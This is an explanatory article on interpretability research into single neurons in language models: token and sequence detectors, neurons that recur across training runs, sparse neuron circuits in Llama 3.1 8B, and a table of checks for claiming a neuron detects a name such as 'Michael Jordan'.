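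A neuron that responds only to one current token isn't an AND gate. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on "Jordan" as the current token, no weight on the previous token and a threshold of 0.5. Its output is 0.5 for both "Michael Jordan" and "Alexis Jordan" and 0 for "Michael Phelps". Having "Michael" as the previous token doesn't change the output, so the neuron has no non-linear excess. A neuron that detects several forms of a word is an OR gate, which is easy for one neuron to implement because only one of the forms can be the current token.

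Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect sequences of three tokens. They allowed each neuron up to 50 sequences and otherwise applied similar 95% conditions. Larger models again had more of these neurons, and the number of detected sequences jumped sharply at 30 billion parameters. If the last token is common, meeting these conditions is good evidence that the neuron depends on the earlier tokens, because it must stay off in the many other contexts where the last token appears. It is little evidence if the last token is rare, because a neuron that detects only that token could also meet the conditions. For example, if a token occurs after only 20 different pairs of tokens in the whole sample, an ordinary detector for that token would also count as a detector of 20 three-token sequences.

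More than 80% of OPT's token detectors write an output that points away from the tokens they detect, while promoting likely next tokens. For example, a detector for "school" suppresses "school" and promotes "district". This role differs from storing facts about a name, and it may not carry over to newer models. In gated models, Gerstner and Schütze found enrichment neurons, which strengthen what they detect. Neurons that remove what they detect become more common in later layers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Voita and colleagues compared the OPT neurons' outputs with vocabulary tokens, whereas Gerstner and Schütze compared outputs with the neurons' own input weights.

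### How common clean detectors are

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that reappear when the same model is retrained from a different random start. They compared activations on 100 million tokens across five versions of a model. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had a close counterpart in the other versions, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

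These neurons look much more like clean detectors than the other neurons do. They tend to have large weights and a strongly negative bias, and their pre-activations are usually negative but occasionally very high. One of them is on almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Unlike a token detector, which depends only on the current token, it depends only on the previous one.

The other neurons' pre-activations usually follow a roughly normal distribution, with no sign of a separate "on" state. This suggests that few neurons are clean detectors of anything common, but kurtosis, the measure the researchers used, can't rule out a detector for a rare name. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more frequent. If a neuron's pre-activation were ten standard deviations higher than usual on "Michael Jordan", and the name accounted for one token in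 a million, the neuron's kurtosis would rise only to about 3.01. A search for neurons that reappear across training runs could also miss such a detector, because a model may have a dedicated neuron for a name in one run and not in the next.

### Sparse circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different argument for taking single neurons seriously. Many researchers avoid neurons because so many are polysemantic, and work instead with features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Arora and colleagues asked whether these features really allow smaller circuits than neurons do.

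Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where it has to choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" or "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the neurons that contributed most, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing only those neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features had to be about as large.

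Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons measured the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, and each entry mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's activation before that mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap.

The 200 neurons may still be polysemantic, because a circuit describes their behaviour on a narrow set of inputs and polysemanticity depends on their behaviour on all text. For example, a neuron that responds to plural subjects, chemical formulas and Portuguese verbs would give a clear signal for plural subjects in a test made up of short English sentences about parents and athletes, because its other triggers are absent.

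Even if each circuit uses few neurons, the average neuron belongs to many circuits when a model has enough behaviours. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 459,000 neurons. If it has a million different behaviours and each depends on 200 neurons, the average neuron belongs to about 436 circuits. Similarly, each of Pythia's compound-word neurons is used for many phrases.

In Arora and colleagues' most detailed example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which means getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which another system had written. One neuron in their "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that promotes "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Both can help with this question without being detectors for Dallas or Austin.

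These neurons can still have specific effects. Changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 switched the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Changing whole groups of neurons altered the top answer to the Dallas question for five of the six groups. But the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons in a way that favoured those easiest to explain, so the example can't show how interpretable the whole circuit is. The example also doesn't test a conjunction of two name tokens.

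### Checks for a claimed word detector

A researcher who claims to have found a neuron for "Michael Jordan" should be able to show that it passes all of these checks.

| Check | Expected result for a real detector | What the check can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change only the surname, as in "Michael Phelps" | Little or no response | A neuron that detects "Michael" as the previous token |
| Change only the first name, as in "Alexis Jordan" | Little or no response | A neuron that detects "Jordan" |
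| Reverse the order: "Jordan Michael" | Little or no response at either word | A neuron that responds to both words in any order |
| Record the neuron on ordinary text | Active almost only on the name | A polysemantic neuron |
| Replace its activation with an average | Worse recall of facts about Michael Jordan in particular | A neuron that later layers ignore |

When swapping tokens, the researcher should pair each half of the name with many others, including ones that form famous names such as "Michael Jackson". Each response should be examined separately, because an average can hide a strong response to a few wrong names. The neuron should not fire on either token of the reversed name, "Jordan Michael". Testing a phrase such as "Michael met Jordan" is also useful, because early attention heads might copy "Michael" even when it isn't part of the name.

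A sample of a neuron's activations on ordinary text must include moderate and weak ones as well as the strongest. Suppose "Michael Jordan" accounts for one token in a million, and a neuron fires on every occurrence of the name and on one in 10,000 other tokens. Only about 1% of its activations would be on the name, even if the name produced all of the 20 strongest. The sample must also be large, since 5 million tokens would contain the name only about five times. In models with gated neurons, it should also include strongly negative activations, because they may have quite different triggers.

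The causal test should replace the neuron's activation with its average over many people's names, rather than a negative multiple of the activation, to keep the neuron within its normal range. The controls should include people who share one of the words, such as Michael Jackson, and people who share facts with Michael Jordan, such as other Chicago Bulls players. If recall gets worse for all of them, the neuron affects the model's recall but isn't specific to Michael Jordan.
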